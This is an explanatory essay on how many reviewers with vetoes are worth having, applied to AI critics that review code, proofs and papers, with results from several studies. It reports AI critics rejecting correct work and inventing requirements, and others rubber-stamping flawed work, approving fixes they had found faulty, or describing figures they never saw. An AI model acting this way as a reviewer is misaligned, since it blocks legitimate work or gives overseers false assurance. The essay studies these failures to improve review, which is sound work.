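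In the table, a proposal that goes ahead scores +1 if it is good and −1 if it is bad, and a rejected proposal scores 0. The figures are average scores per proposal.

| Arrangement | Good passed | Bad passed | Value if 50% are good | Value if 80% are good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0.60 |
| One reviewer | 90% | 30% | 0.30 | 0.66 |
| Hierarchy of two | 81% | 9% | 0.36 | 0.63 |
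| Polyarchy of two | 99% | 51% | 0.24 | 0.69 |
| Majority of three | 97% | 22% | 0.38 | 0.73 |

The hierarchy does better than the polyarchy when half the proposals are good, but worse when 80% are. At 80%, it also does worse than a single reviewer. How many vetoes are worth having therefore depends on the mix of good and bad proposals, as in Hamilton's case for the president's veto.

A majority of three does better than either arrangement of two in both columns, although none of its members has a veto. Sah and Stiglitz point out that if reviews cost nothing, a committee that can choose how many votes to require never does worse than a hierarchy or polyarchy of the same size, because it could adopt the rule of either one. Vetoes are more useful when most proposals are bad. If only 20% are good, a majority of three is worth 0.02 per proposal and a hierarchy of four is worth 0.12.

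### Longer chains

Imagine 100 proposals, half of them good, going through a chain of reviewers who each have a veto. The first reviewer passes 45 good proposals and 15 bad ones, and the second passes 40.5 good and 4.5 bad. A third would stop about three of the remaining bad proposals and four of the good ones, so a third veto would do more harm than good.

Each reviewer blocks 10% of the good proposals that arrive and 70% of the bad ones, so another veto helps only while the ratio of good proposals to bad is below seven to one. Each reviewer also triples that ratio. If half the proposals are good at the start, the ratio reaches nine to one after two reviewers, so two vetoes are best. If 80% are good, the ratio starts at four to one, and one veto is best. If 20% are good, four vetoes are best, though barely better than three.

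If a bad proposal does four times as much harm as a good one does good, the limit rises from 7:1 to 28:1. Even when half the proposals are good, a third veto is then clearly worth having, and a fourth is barely worth having.

Sah and Stiglitz give a general formula for the best number of levels. Without review costs, it is

*n* = ln(*B* × ln *b* / ln *g*) / ln(*g*/*b*)

Here *g* and *b* are the shares of good and bad proposals that each reviewer passes, and *B* is the total harm the bad proposals would do divided by the total value of the good ones. With the original stakes, the formula gives 2.2 when half the proposals are good, 1.0 when 80% are, and 3.5 when 20% are.

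Long chains of reviewers reject most good proposals even when each reviewer approves most of them. If ten reviewers each independently reject 10% of good proposals, only 35% pass (0.9 to the tenth power). The Port of Oakland's dredging plan needed the consent of at least eight agencies. If each had independently approved a sound plan 90% of the time, the plan would have had a 43% chance of clearing all eight.

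The same arithmetic applies when a developer asks one AI critic ten times, if its errors are independent each time. A pipeline that requires ten approvals is a hierarchy, and it passes 35% of good drafts. A pipeline that allows ten attempts and stops at the first approval is a polyarchy. It passes 97% of bad drafts, because the critic has a 30% chance of wrongly approving a bad draft on each attempt.

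### The cost of reviewing and waiting

In a hierarchy, the second reviewer sees only the proposals that the first one approved, which is 60 out of 100 when half are good. Adding the second reviewer raises the average value by 0.06 and adds an average of 0.6 reviews per proposal, so it is worthwhile if a review costs less than a tenth of what a good proposal is worth. A majority vote of three reviewers who all see every proposal needs 1.4 more reviews per proposal than the hierarchy and raises the average value by another 0.018. For that to be worthwhile, a review would have to cost less than about 1.3% of a good proposal's value.

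Reviewing in sequence also takes longer. Sah and Stiglitz suggest counting delay as a loss on each accepted proposal, which grows with the number of reviews the proposal went through. Suppose each review takes a month, and each month of waiting removes 5% of a good proposal's original value. A chain of ten reviewers then passes 35% of the good proposals at half their value, so it delivers about 17% of the original value of all the good proposals. If all ten reviewers worked at the same time, the wait would be one month, but each would have to read every proposal.

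### When a rejected proposal can come back

So far a rejection has been final, but many reviewers send work back for changes. Suppose each rejected proposal returns once, with no penalty. Good proposals stay good, and revision turns half of the rejected bad ones into good ones. If half the proposals are good to begin with, one reviewer is worth 0.45 per proposal, two reviewers with vetoes 0.60, three 0.62 and four 0.60. The best number of vetoes rises from two to three, because a false rejection now does less damage and a correct one may produce a good proposal.

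Revision can also reverse the ranking of vetoes and polyarchy. When 80% of proposals are good, two reviewers with vetoes are now worth 0.82, compared with 0.72 for a polyarchy of two.

All this depends on the revisions fixing something. If a bad proposal keeps returning unchanged, each attempt gives it another chance to pass. Over ten attempts, it has a 61% chance of getting past two reviewers who each have a veto.

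Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, had AI models revise their proofs using a method that rejects a proof if any of several AI checks finds a flaw. On the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 13 points out of 42 when it answered directly. It scored 22 when it kept revising until its proofs passed checks of the whole proof and then of smaller and smaller parts, but this used almost eight times as much text as answering directly. Checking each whole proof 12 times instead used ten times as much text as answering directly and scored 17. Six problems are too few to say much about the size of the gain, and on another set of problems the process sometimes spoiled a correct solution.

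### Reviewers who make the same mistakes

A second reviewer is less useful if she tends to make the same mistakes as the first. Suppose she repeats the first reviewer's verdict half the time and judges independently otherwise. A hierarchy of two then passes 85.5% of good proposals and 19.5% of bad ones. When half the proposals are good, the hierarchy is worth 0.33, so she adds 0.03 instead of the 0.06 an independent reviewer would add. An exact copy of the first reviewer would add nothing and cost just as much. But where a second independent veto would do more harm than good, a copy does less harm.

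This probably helps to explain what Huang and colleagues found when they tried their checks on 1,000 human-graded olympiad solutions. A single check by OpenAI's GPT-5-mini passed 92% of the correct solutions. With up to seven checks, any of which could reject a solution, 85% still passed. Seven independent checks would have passed only 55%. The extra checks raised the share of wrong solutions caught from about 66% to 82%, while independent checks would have raised it to nearly 100%. These figures are only a rough measure of shared errors, because the later checks looked at parts of a solution and not every solution went through all seven. The graders had also missed errors in some of the "correct" solutions.

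Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured shared errors more directly. Nine AI models from seven developers judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people and calculated how many independent votes the nine were worth:

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

Here *k* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the formula gives 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this above 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas nine independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. The formula describes a panel's pooled votes, so it does not measure exactly how much a chain of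 vetoes would filter, but shared errors weaken both the panel and the chain.

Using different models may help, though the evidence is mixed. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of AI labelling for online shops, found that 21 combinations of model and prompt were worth about 2.6 independent votes. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a family of models and 0.34 between families, so adding a model from a new family helped more than adding a new prompt. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), two judges that differed only in the random seed used in training had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. But Kohli found little difference between pairs of models from the same developer and pairs from different developers, and in each of the three most similar pairs, the two models came from different developers.

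People share errors too. Kohli estimated that ten people were equivalent to between four and six independent votes on the same tasks, which is better than the nine models did.

### Reviewers who rely on each other

Reviewers may also change how they judge when they know that others have a veto. Sah and Stiglitz recognised in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986) that an organisation's structure influences the errors people make within it. On juries, for example, such changes in judgement can defeat the purpose of a veto.

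Requiring a jury to be unanimous to convict gives each juror a veto over conviction. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) showed in *Convicting the Innocent* that this can put innocent defendants at greater risk instead of protecting them. A juror's vote makes a difference only if all the others vote to convict. Suppose half of defendants are guilty, and the evidence independently points each of 12 jurors to the right verdict 80% of the time. If the other 11 follow their own reading of the evidence and all vote to convict, the odds of guilt are about a million to one, even if the evidence points the last juror toward innocence. She should therefore vote to convict. But the others can reason the same way, and if they do, their votes are much weaker evidence of guilt.

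In their model, if jurors want to convict only when they are at least 90% sure, the unanimity rule leads those who doubt the defendant's guilt to vote to convict 58% of the time. The jury convicts 0.7% of innocent defendants and acquits about two thirds of guilty ones. If seven votes were enough to convict, jurors could follow their own evidence, and the jury would convict 0.4% of innocent defendants and acquit 2% of guilty ones. The unanimity rule therefore makes both errors more common.

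The third reviewer in the chain is in a similar position. Of the proposals she would want to reject, about four are good for every three that are bad. If she knows this and cares about the result, she should approve everything. An extra veto can therefore lead to rubber-stamping even though nobody overrules an objection. Sah and Stiglitz checked whether reviewers who think strategically would still follow their own judgement, and found conditions under which they would. But they compared following it only with doing the opposite, not with always approving.

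Some people do vote this way. In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000), groups of three or six people made a jury-like choice. Under the unanimity rule, many voted for the equivalent of conviction when their own information pointed to innocence. Feddersen and Pesendorfer's theory predicted individuals' votes roughly correctly, but it predicted the groups' decisions less well.

Real jurors can also talk to each other, and a split jury usually leads to a mistrial instead of an acquittal. According to *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997), either feature can make it reasonable for jurors to vote on their own evidence, and unanimity then produces fewer errors than any other rule. If a split jury means a new trial, a juror's vote also matters when all the others want to acquit, so she can no longer assume that they think the defendant is guilty. But Feddersen, quoted in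 Chen's *Judging the Jury Vote* (2002), says unanimity seems to promote discussion less well than some people had thought.

### Choosing a number

Sah and Stiglitz assume that all reviewers want the same thing and differ only in judgement, but politicians often want different things. A senator who opposes a bill because it would hurt her state may block good and bad versions equally often. If she blocks 60% of each, she removes most of the good proposals without raising the share of good ones among those that remain. As in Tsebelis's theory, knowing where such players stand is more useful than knowing how many there are. Politicians also affect which proposals reach them, because sponsors drop bills they expect someone to veto.

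AI critics are more likely to share aims, since a developer can give them all the same instructions. They are much less likely to be independent, especially when they are copies of one model. A critic that sees only the draft cannot adjust for how many others will review it, but one that also sees earlier approvals might rely on them.

A developer could choose the number of critics without assuming they are independent. She would run every critic on a set of drafts whose quality she already knows, with about the same share of bad ones as in real use. Kohli's estimate of effective votes stabilized after about 200 items, which suggests a rough size for the set, though rare and serious flaws would need many more. She would then count, separately, the bad and good drafts that each critic alone stopped. A critic's veto is worth keeping if the harm it prevents is greater than the value it destroys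 plus the money and time spent on review. If writers can revise, she should run the whole process with and without that critic and compare the final drafts, because a false rejection may do no lasting damage.

Governments have no such set of answers, but they could experiment with one veto at a time. If a permit needs the consent of eight agencies, a legislature could remove one agency's veto over a randomly chosen half of the projects and let it only advise on those. Researchers could then compare how long the projects in each group took, how many went ahead and how much damage they did.

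## Do AI critics reject good work?

AI critics do reject good work. In experiments, they have rejected anywhere from none of it to over 90%, depending on the model, the task and the instructions.

Developers have known since at least 2024 that AI critics can find fault with good work. That year, OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to find bugs in code that ChatGPT had written. It caught more bugs than the people OpenAI paid to review code, but it also reported bugs that did not exist. When OpenAI adjusted it to write more thorough critiques, it reported more real bugs and more nonexistent ones. People working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did alone, and reported fewer that did not exist.

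### Correct programs that critics rejected

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, measured both kinds of error on the same tasks. They used more than 700 short Python tasks from three public collections, HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs, each with a written description, a correct program and a faulty one. Five models read the description with one of the programs and, without being able to run the code, judged whether the program matched the description.

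Jin and Chen gave each model three prompts. The shortest asked only for a yes or no, and another also asked for a short explanation. The full prompt asked for a yes or no and then, if the answer was no, an explanation and a corrected program. The table compares the shortest and full prompts on HumanEval.

| Model | Correct programs rejected, yes/no prompt | Correct programs rejected, full prompt | Faulty programs accepted, yes/no prompt | Faulty programs accepted, full prompt |
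|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 73.2% | 2.4% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 36.0% | 2.4% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 34.1% | 8.5% | 5.5% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% | 48.8% | 6.7% | 4.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 84.1% | 17.1% | 6.1% |

In all three collections, every model rejected more correct programs with the full prompt than with the yes/no prompt. On MBPP, GPT-4o rejected 184 correct programs with the yes/no prompt and 451 with the full prompt. It had accepted only 19 faulty programs with the yes/no prompt, so switching to the full prompt meant rejecting 267 more correct programs to stop at most 19 faulty ones. The switch is worth making only if accepting a faulty program does at least 14 times as much harm as rejecting a correct one.

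The full prompt also makes an objection less informative. Suppose 80 of every 100 programs are correct, as in the earlier committee example. At the HumanEval rates, GPT-4o would object to about 21 correct programs and 20 faulty ones with the yes/no prompt, so nearly half of its objections would be right. With the full prompt it would object to 59 correct programs and 20 faulty ones, so only a quarter would be right. A programmer who received those objections would soon be tempted to ignore them.

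The increase for Claude is less certain than the one for GPT-4o. In a later experiment with the full prompt, Jin and Chen recorded a false-rejection rate of 46.0% for Claude on HumanEval, up from 36.0% the first time. Both figures are above 26.2%, but the 10-point gap between them is as large as the original increase. Jin and Chen also tried only one wording of each prompt.

The models are old, too. GPT-4o came out in May 2024, and the newest of the five, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in September 2025. The results show that changing the prompt can greatly increase false rejections, but the percentages aren't reliable estimates for current models.

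### What the critics complained about

Jin and Chen sorted the reasons the models gave in 4,190 false rejections. In almost half (48.2%), the model claimed that the program's logic was wrong, often without naming an input on which it would fail. In another 14.1%, the model rejected the program for breaking a requirement that was not in the description. Mistaken claims about boundary cases, such as a loop that supposedly stops one step too early, made up 13.2%, and misreadings of the description made up 11.7%. Complaints about style or speed were rare.

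Some of the invented requirements may have been reasonable guesses. Jin and Chen concede that a vague description can fit several programs, and that a model might reject the official solution because it read the task in another plausible way. The true rate of unreasonable rejections is therefore probably somewhat lower than reported.

The explanations did not always match the verdicts. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 61 answers, and in 93% of those it rejected a program while describing it as correct. Gemini contradicted itself 147 times, and in 88% of those cases it accepted a program while describing a defect in it. When a critic correctly rejected a faulty program, its explanation correctly described what would go wrong at least 91% of the time, but identified the right kind of mistake only 38% to 75% of the time, depending on the model and the collection. Jin and Chen used GPT-4o to grade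 the explanations, so these figures may contain errors.

### False objections to real papers

Scientific papers are a harder test than short programs, because even a good paper usually contains something to criticise. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, tested twelve AI reviewing systems on 15 recent papers in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning. They inserted 357 errors into copies of the papers to see how many each system found. They also had each system review the original papers, and used AI judges and automatic checks to decide which of its objections were false.

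The false-flag rate is the share of a system's objections that are clearly false, so it does not measure how much good work the system would block. With a one-sentence prompt, GPT-5.5 raised 131 objections to the 15 machine-learning papers, almost nine per paper, and only 12 of them were clearly false. If every objection were a veto, hardly any paper would get through. Such a critic needs a rule for deciding which problems are serious enough to stop the work.

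The table gives the false-flag rates of four of the systems with three prompts. The one-sentence prompt asked for a referee report. The short list (471 words) named four kinds of error to look for. The long instructions (almost 6,000 words) also explained in detail how to look for them. Claude Code is an agent that can run programs and read files, and here it used Claude Opus 4.7.

| System | Astrophysics: one sentence | Astrophysics: short list | Astrophysics: long instructions | Machine learning: one sentence | Machine learning: short list | Machine learning: long instructions |
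|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.0% | 19.3% | 5.2% | 5.9% | 10.9% | 11.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 8.7% | 17.1% | 3.4% | 9.2% | 21.4% | 13.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.0% | 27.3% | 5.6% | 3.5% | 21.4% | 22.7% |
| Claude Code | 7.4% | 16.7% | 3.5% | 7.4% | 12.0% | 6.8% |

The short list raised every system's false-flag rate in both fields, but it also helped them find more of the inserted errors. On astrophysics papers, Claude Opus 4.7 found 36.7% of the errors with the one-sentence prompt and 52.5% with the short list. With the long instructions it found 53.3%, about the same as with the short list, but its false-flag rate was about a quarter as high. So a critic can sometimes become more thorough without raising many more false flags. On machine-learning papers, however, the long instructions produced about as many false flags as the short list for Claude and Gemini.

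A false-flag rate can also rise while the number of false objections falls. On the machine-learning papers, the long instructions cut GPT-5.5's false objections from 12 to 9 and its total objections from 131 to 69, so the rate rose from 9.2% to 13.0%. An author who has to answer every false objection would still prefer the long instructions.

Objections to mathematics were the least reliable. Across the systems built on leading models, 30% of mathematical objections to astrophysics papers and 67% of those to machine-learning papers were false, compared with 3% of general objections, such as a claimed mismatch between a paper's methods and its results. Mathematical objections made up half of all false objections.

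Zubeldia and colleagues do not explain this difference. One possible reason is that a mathematical claim is often plainly true or false, while a complaint about unclear methods is hard to call clearly false. The objections were also checked differently. A panel of three AI models judged the general ones, and a program that uses computer algebra and checks units judged the mathematical ones. That program is part of SKEPTHICAL, the reviewing system that Zubeldia and colleagues built. SKEPTHICAL had low false-flag rates, 2.8% on astrophysics and 4.0% on machine learning, but it had already put its mathematical objections through the same kind of check that later graded them.

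The rates are rough. The AI judges often disagreed with each other about the general objections, no human checked their verdicts on false flags, and each field had only 15 papers.

### Critics that miss almost everything

Other AI reviewers make the opposite mistake of overlooking flaws. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) had two models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, review 165 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. He inserted 145 errors into 55 of the papers and checked that a careful reader could detect each one. Some errors reversed a conclusion while evidence elsewhere in the paper still supported the original. The models found 12.1% of the errors, and 22.2% when the prompt told them to cross-check the paper's claims against its results and figures.

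The AI reviewers' scores were hardly related to quality. Human reviewers gave an average of 3.4 out of 10 to the papers that clearly deserved rejection and 6.8 to those that clearly deserved acceptance. Reading the text alone, the models gave every group an average between 7.0 and 7.2. An AI editor then read the papers and reviews, and its decisions matched a simple rule of accepting any paper with an average score of at least 6. Since good and bad papers had nearly the same scores, this is close to rubber-stamping. Half of the reviews written without access to the figures described figures anyway, so a lenient reviewer can invent things as easily as a strict one.

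The instruction to cross-check almost doubled the share of errors found, but Alharbi used it only on papers with inserted errors, so the experiment did not measure how many false objections it would cause on sound papers. Both models also predate the conference's September 2025 deadline. GPT-5.5, a newer model, found over 60% of the errors in Zubeldia and colleagues' test with a one-sentence prompt. However, that test used different errors, and Gemini 3.1 Pro found only about 12% of them with the same prompt.

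Small models that grade answers also seem to err towards approval. In about 60% to 65% of their mistakes, the three best small judges in *SLMJury* (2026) accepted a wrong answer. These figures don't show how often the judges accept wrong answers or reject right ones, because the split also depends on how many of the answers were wrong.

A single reviewer can both miss real faults and invent others. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) describes AI reviews of the instruction files that tell coding agents how to work on a project. A human reviewer pointed out that one file referred to a folder that did not exist, but the AI reviewer praised the same file for its correct folder structure. Other AI reviews contained made-up concerns. Making such a reviewer stricter or more lenient would only reduce one kind of error by increasing the other.

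### Why would a critic object to good work?

One explanation is that the prompt implies that the work has a fault. Jin and Chen's full prompt includes two steps that apply only if the answer is no, which may suggest that no is expected. This explanation has the most experimental support. For GPT-4o on HumanEval, asking for an explanation raised the false-rejection rate from 26.2% to 58.5%, and also asking for a fix raised it to 73.2%.

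The prompts require the verdict before the explanation, and a language model writes its answer from beginning to end. GPT-4o had therefore already given its verdict when it began to explain the code, so writing the explanation probably did not lead it to find a fault. The request for an explanation seems to have made it stricter from the start.

The effect is not universal. Asking for an explanation made Mistral Small reject fewer correct programs on all three collections, and it barely changed Gemini's results on HumanEval and MBPP. Nor does every model invent faults when someone asks it to look for them. Pusch, Courtiol and Conrad (2026), in *A Human-in-the-Loop, LLM-Centered Architecture for Knowledge-Graph Question Answering*, asked five models to explain database queries and point out any errors. The models flagged between 0% and 47% of the correct queries:

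| Model | Correct queries flagged (of 15) | Faulty queries flagged (of 75) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 7 | 51 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5 | 64 |
| o1-preview | 1 | 66 |
| o3-mini | 0 | 58 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 0 | 67 |

DeepSeek Reasoner caught the most faults and raised no false alarms, so finding more faults did not require flagging more correct queries. But the test included only 15 correct queries, so a model with no false alarms could still have a true false-alarm rate of up to about 20%. The differences in false alarms between models were not statistically significant. The models also date from 2024 and early 2025.

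The format in which a judge is asked to respond may also prompt complaints. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tests whether AI judges notice that an answer relies on a document that a newer one has replaced. It asks the judge for a list of findings and counts false alarms in two ways. One count includes only mistaken claims that a newer document has replaced the one cited, or that a document is not yet published. The other includes any complaint about a correct answer, because a request for findings may prompt the judge to supply some. Comparing the two would show how many false alarms come from misunderstanding the documents and how many may come from the request itself.

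Another explanation is that the critic loses nothing by objecting. Suppose a critic estimates a 10% chance that a program is faulty. If it loses points only for false acceptances, it should reject the program, because rejecting carries no penalty. If it loses 5 points for a false acceptance and 1 for a false rejection, it should accept, because a 90% chance of losing 1 point is worse than a 10% chance of losing 5.

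Neither Jin and Chen nor Zubeldia and colleagues tested this. A simple test would be to give the same critic the same programs while varying the stated penalty for a false rejection. If its verdicts did not change, the critic would be either ignoring the penalty or misjudging the code. Developers could also apply a real penalty during training, which might work better than telling the critic about one.

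The remaining explanation is that the critic can't test its claims. A programmer who suspects that a loop stops too early can run the program to check. Jin and Chen's critics could only read the code. When they wrongly rejected a program, the most common reason was a claim about its logic, a kind of claim that running the code can often refute.

### Running the fix

Jin and Chen turned this idea into a remedy. If a critic rejects a program and writes a corrected version, a *filter* runs both versions and compares them. It uses the benchmark's own tests, together with extra tests that GPT-4o writes from the description. The result depends on which version passes:

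- If both pass and give the same outputs, the fix was unnecessary, and the filter overturns the rejection.
- If the original passes and the fix fails, the critic would have broken a working program, and the filter again overturns the rejection.
- If the original fails and the fix passes, the rejection stands.
- If both fail, the filter falls back on the benchmark's own tests and lets the critic judge again, up to twice, with information about the failed tests. If that settles nothing, the rejection stands.

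Averaged over the five models, the false-rejection rate with the full prompt fell from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval, from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP, and from 51.0% to 24.0% on QuixBugs. The average false-acceptance rate rose by about one percentage point on HumanEval and by two on QuixBugs, and hardly changed on MBPP. The QuixBugs tests are often shallow, so a faulty program can pass them.

These results overstate how well the filter would work in ordinary use, because it checks the correct programs with the tests that come with the benchmark. A developer who had such good tests could run them instead of asking a critic. In ordinary work the tests are incomplete, which is one reason to want a critic. A more realistic trial would let the filter use only the tests that GPT-4o wrote from the description. The published results do not show how much of the improvement would remain in that trial.

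The principle is still useful because it replaces an argument about whether the code is wrong with a comparison that a computer can make. It also gives the critic's fix a purpose even when the fix is bad. But it applies only where somebody can run the work or check it mechanically, so it would not help much with an essay or a policy proposal.

Zubeldia and colleagues' audit gives some further evidence on the value of testing. With the long instructions, Claude Code had lower false-flag rates than a single call to the same model (3.5% versus 5.2% on astrophysics, and 6.8% versus 11.5% on machine learning). With the one-sentence prompt, its rates were higher than the single call's in both fields. In the astrophysics runs with that prompt, it never wrote a script to check anything, although it could have. So a critic may need explicit instructions to use its tools. But there were few false flags,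 and the two set-ups differed in more than the ability to run code.

Jin and Chen also suggest that a critic should have to quote the requirement a program breaks and give an input that makes the program fail. They did not test this rule, but it would target the two most common reasons for false rejection. A critic could not easily quote a requirement it had invented, and a programmer could try the input in seconds.

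A developer could also easily separate the verdict from the explanation by asking for a plain yes or no, then requesting reasons in a new conversation only after a no. On HumanEval, this would have kept GPT-4o's false-rejection rate at 26% instead of 73%, but it would have accepted 2.4% of the faulty programs.

### Do newer models reject less good work?

In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), Claude Opus 5 caught 71.9% of the bugs in proposed software changes, while the older Claude Opus 4.6 caught 47.7%. This does not show that the newer model rejects less good work, because a critic can also catch more bugs by objecting to more things.

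*CR-Bench-v2* (2026) criticises earlier tests of AI code review for failing to measure *precision*, the share of a reviewer's comments that are right. It therefore measures both how many known defects a reviewer finds and what share of its comments a programmer could act on. Even the strongest systems found only about a third of the defects, a far smaller share than Opus 5 found in the other test. Detection rates from different tests are not comparable, and false-rejection rates probably aren't either.

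Newer models may also hold back objections unless asked for them. In *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (2026), eight models acted as judges in court cases where a lawyer's argument contained a planted error. They adopted the error in only 2.9% of rulings, but with ordinary instructions they named and corrected it in only 9%. When the prompt said that correcting errors was their duty, the correction rate rose to 25%, and for Claude Opus 5 it rose from 53% to 84%. Asking for objections can therefore bring out justified ones, and a developer who softens the prompt to avoid false rejections may lose some of them.

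False-rejection rates do not fall steadily as models improve. Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model in Jin and Chen's study, had the highest rate in all three collections. But Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest, rejected 58.5% of the correct MBPP programs with the yes/no prompt, while the older GPT-4o rejected 35.9%. The critics in Tanveer's experiment on olympiad mathematics had false-rejection rates of 35% and 2%. More capable models may well reject less good work on average, but the choice of model, task and prompt can easily matter more.

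To measure the trend, researchers would need to give old and new models the same correct work with the same prompts. Repeating Jin and Chen's experiment on current models would be inexpensive, but HumanEval and MBPP have been public since 2021, and newer models may have been trained on the solutions. New programs would be a fairer test, especially if several programmers first agreed that each description had only one reasonable reading.

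Some of the old problems persist in the newest models. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models on software fixes that looked plausible but were sometimes wrong. Most of their false alarms were objections to behaviour that the project's official fix shared, much like the invented requirements in Jin and Chen's study. The models also approved some fixes after identifying what was wrong with them. On its high-effort setting, the Haiku model accepted 28 wrong fixes, including 16 whose defects it had named in its review. A stricter rule for turning a review into a verdict might have stopped those 16 even if the model were no better at finding faults, but it could also have blocked good fixes that the model wrongly doubted.

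## What happens after an AI critic objects?

A critic's error rates do not settle how good the finished work will be, because the writer still has to respond to each objection. There are five possible outcomes:

- *Repair*: the writer turns a wrong answer into a right one.
- *Spoiling*: the writer turns a right answer into a wrong one.
- *Miscorrection*: the writer replaces a wrong answer with another wrong one.
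- *No change*: the writer ignores the objection and returns the same answer.
- *Surrender*: the critic drops a justified objection when it sees the work again.

In a single round of review, each repair raises accuracy, each spoiled answer lowers it, and miscorrections and unchanged answers have no effect. A writer can *capitulate* by abandoning a correct answer when the critic pushes back, and a critic can capitulate by dropping a justified objection when the writer pushes back.

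### Three critics for the same hundred solutions

Tanveer recorded what happened after every rejection in the olympiad experiment. The writer, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, solved 52 of the 100 problems on its own. Three critics then reviewed the same 100 solutions: Flash-Lite itself, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which could solve almost none of the problems.

| | Writer's own model | gpt-oss-20b | Llama 3.1 8B |
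|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected (of 48) | 41 | 27 | 2 |
| – repaired | 9 | 12 | 0 |
| – replaced with another wrong answer | 23 | 12 | 0 |
| – returned unchanged | 9 | 3 | 2 |
| Right answers rejected (of 52) | 18 | 1 | 0 |
| – spoiled | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| – returned unchanged | 15 | 1 | 0 |
| Final accuracy | 58% | 64% | 52% |

Self-review caught the most errors but led to fewer repairs than gpt-oss-20b did. The 12-point gain from gpt-oss-20b is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the 6-point gain from self-review could be, and so could the difference between the two gains. The difference in false rejections is much clearer. Self-review rejected 17 right answers that gpt-oss-20b accepted, and the reverse never happened.

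The writer ignored 15 of the 18 false rejections from self-review, and the three answers it changed all became wrong. In one case, the critic objected that 17 sets of three points could not give 17 different circles, and the writer changed its correct answer of 17 to 7. If all 18 false rejections had led the writer to a wrong answer, accuracy would have fallen to 43%, below the 52% it achieved without any review. Tanveer concludes that the critic was poor but looked safe because the writer rarely revised its answers.

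The writer returned 83% of the wrongly rejected answers unchanged, but only 22% of the rightly rejected ones. It may have worked through each problem again, reaching the same answer when it could solve the problem and a new one when it could not. This would give it some protection against false objections even if it could not judge the critique.

Llama 3.1 8B approved almost everything, often after restating the solution's reasoning in polished language. Its reviews changed none of the 100 final answers but doubled the amount of text the models processed. This result depends on the prompt, since the same model returned mostly empty reviews when given a longer one.

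The experiment was small, with one writer, one revision per problem and only problems with numerical answers, and the critics saw no more than the last 2,000 characters of each solution. It cannot show whether gpt-oss-20b did better because it was a different model or because it was better at mathematics. The 16 unreadable reviews that Tanveer counted as acceptances probably lowered the number of errors it caught, and may have hidden some false rejections. The writer never got a second attempt without a critique, so some repairs may have come from trying again.

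### Revisions that are still wrong

In *Detection Without Correction*, Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade (2026) found that most revised answers were wrong, with a range of 53% to 94% across 14 combinations of model, test and method. They studied models that reviewed their own answers and groups of three that debated over five rounds. They counted every changed answer as a "detection", even if no one had found a fault, so the range does not directly measure how writers respond to a critic. The comparable figures from Tanveer's experiment are 74% for self-review and 50% for gpt-oss-20b.

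These figures do not show that revising does harm, because replacing one wrong answer with another leaves accuracy the same. When three copies of GPT-4.1 debated problems from a mathematics competition, 84% of the changed answers were wrong, but accuracy rose from 36.7% to 45.2%. Nilayam and colleagues think majority voting among the copies may explain much of the gain.

When GPT-4.1 reviewed its own answers to graduate-level questions, a smaller share of the changed answers was wrong (66%), but accuracy still fell from 66.5% to 64.5%. Nilayam and colleagues say that less than 2% of all changes turned a right answer wrong, but this does not fit their own figures. Of the 126 changes in that test, 43 produced a right answer. About 55 of the other 83 must have replaced a right answer with a wrong one for accuracy to fall by two points, unless unreadable answers account for part of the fall.

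The fall matches a well-known 2023 result by Jie Huang and co-authors, who found that language models struggle to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback and sometimes make it worse. Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) suggest a reason in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*. They showed five models and a group of non-experts their own earlier answers and let them revise. On 709 multiple-choice mathematics questions, the non-experts' average accuracy rose from 83% to 88%. No model did significantly better by revising than by answering afresh, and one did slightly worse.

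Tao and colleagues argue that a model shown only its own answer has no new information, so its revision is just another attempt. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the people had no new information either and still improved. Someone who checks a sum can find a mistake without learning anything new about the question. The models must also have been worse than the people at improving an answer by rechecking it.

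### A more precise critic that helped less

A writer can also ignore correct objections. *Precise but Uncoupled* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of organising copies of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on 4,181 competition problems. In a pipeline, one copy planned the work, another wrote the answer, and a third reviewed it. In a group, three copies discussed a shared draft that any of them could revise, and all three had to approve it before submission.

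| | Pipeline | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Objections that pointed to a real error | 86.1% | 64.4% |
| Useful objections followed by a changed answer | 33.6% | 93.5% |
| Repair rate after review | 5.1% | 28.6% |
| False objections to right answers that led to no change | 92% | 71% |
| Final accuracy | 85.2% | 89.2% |

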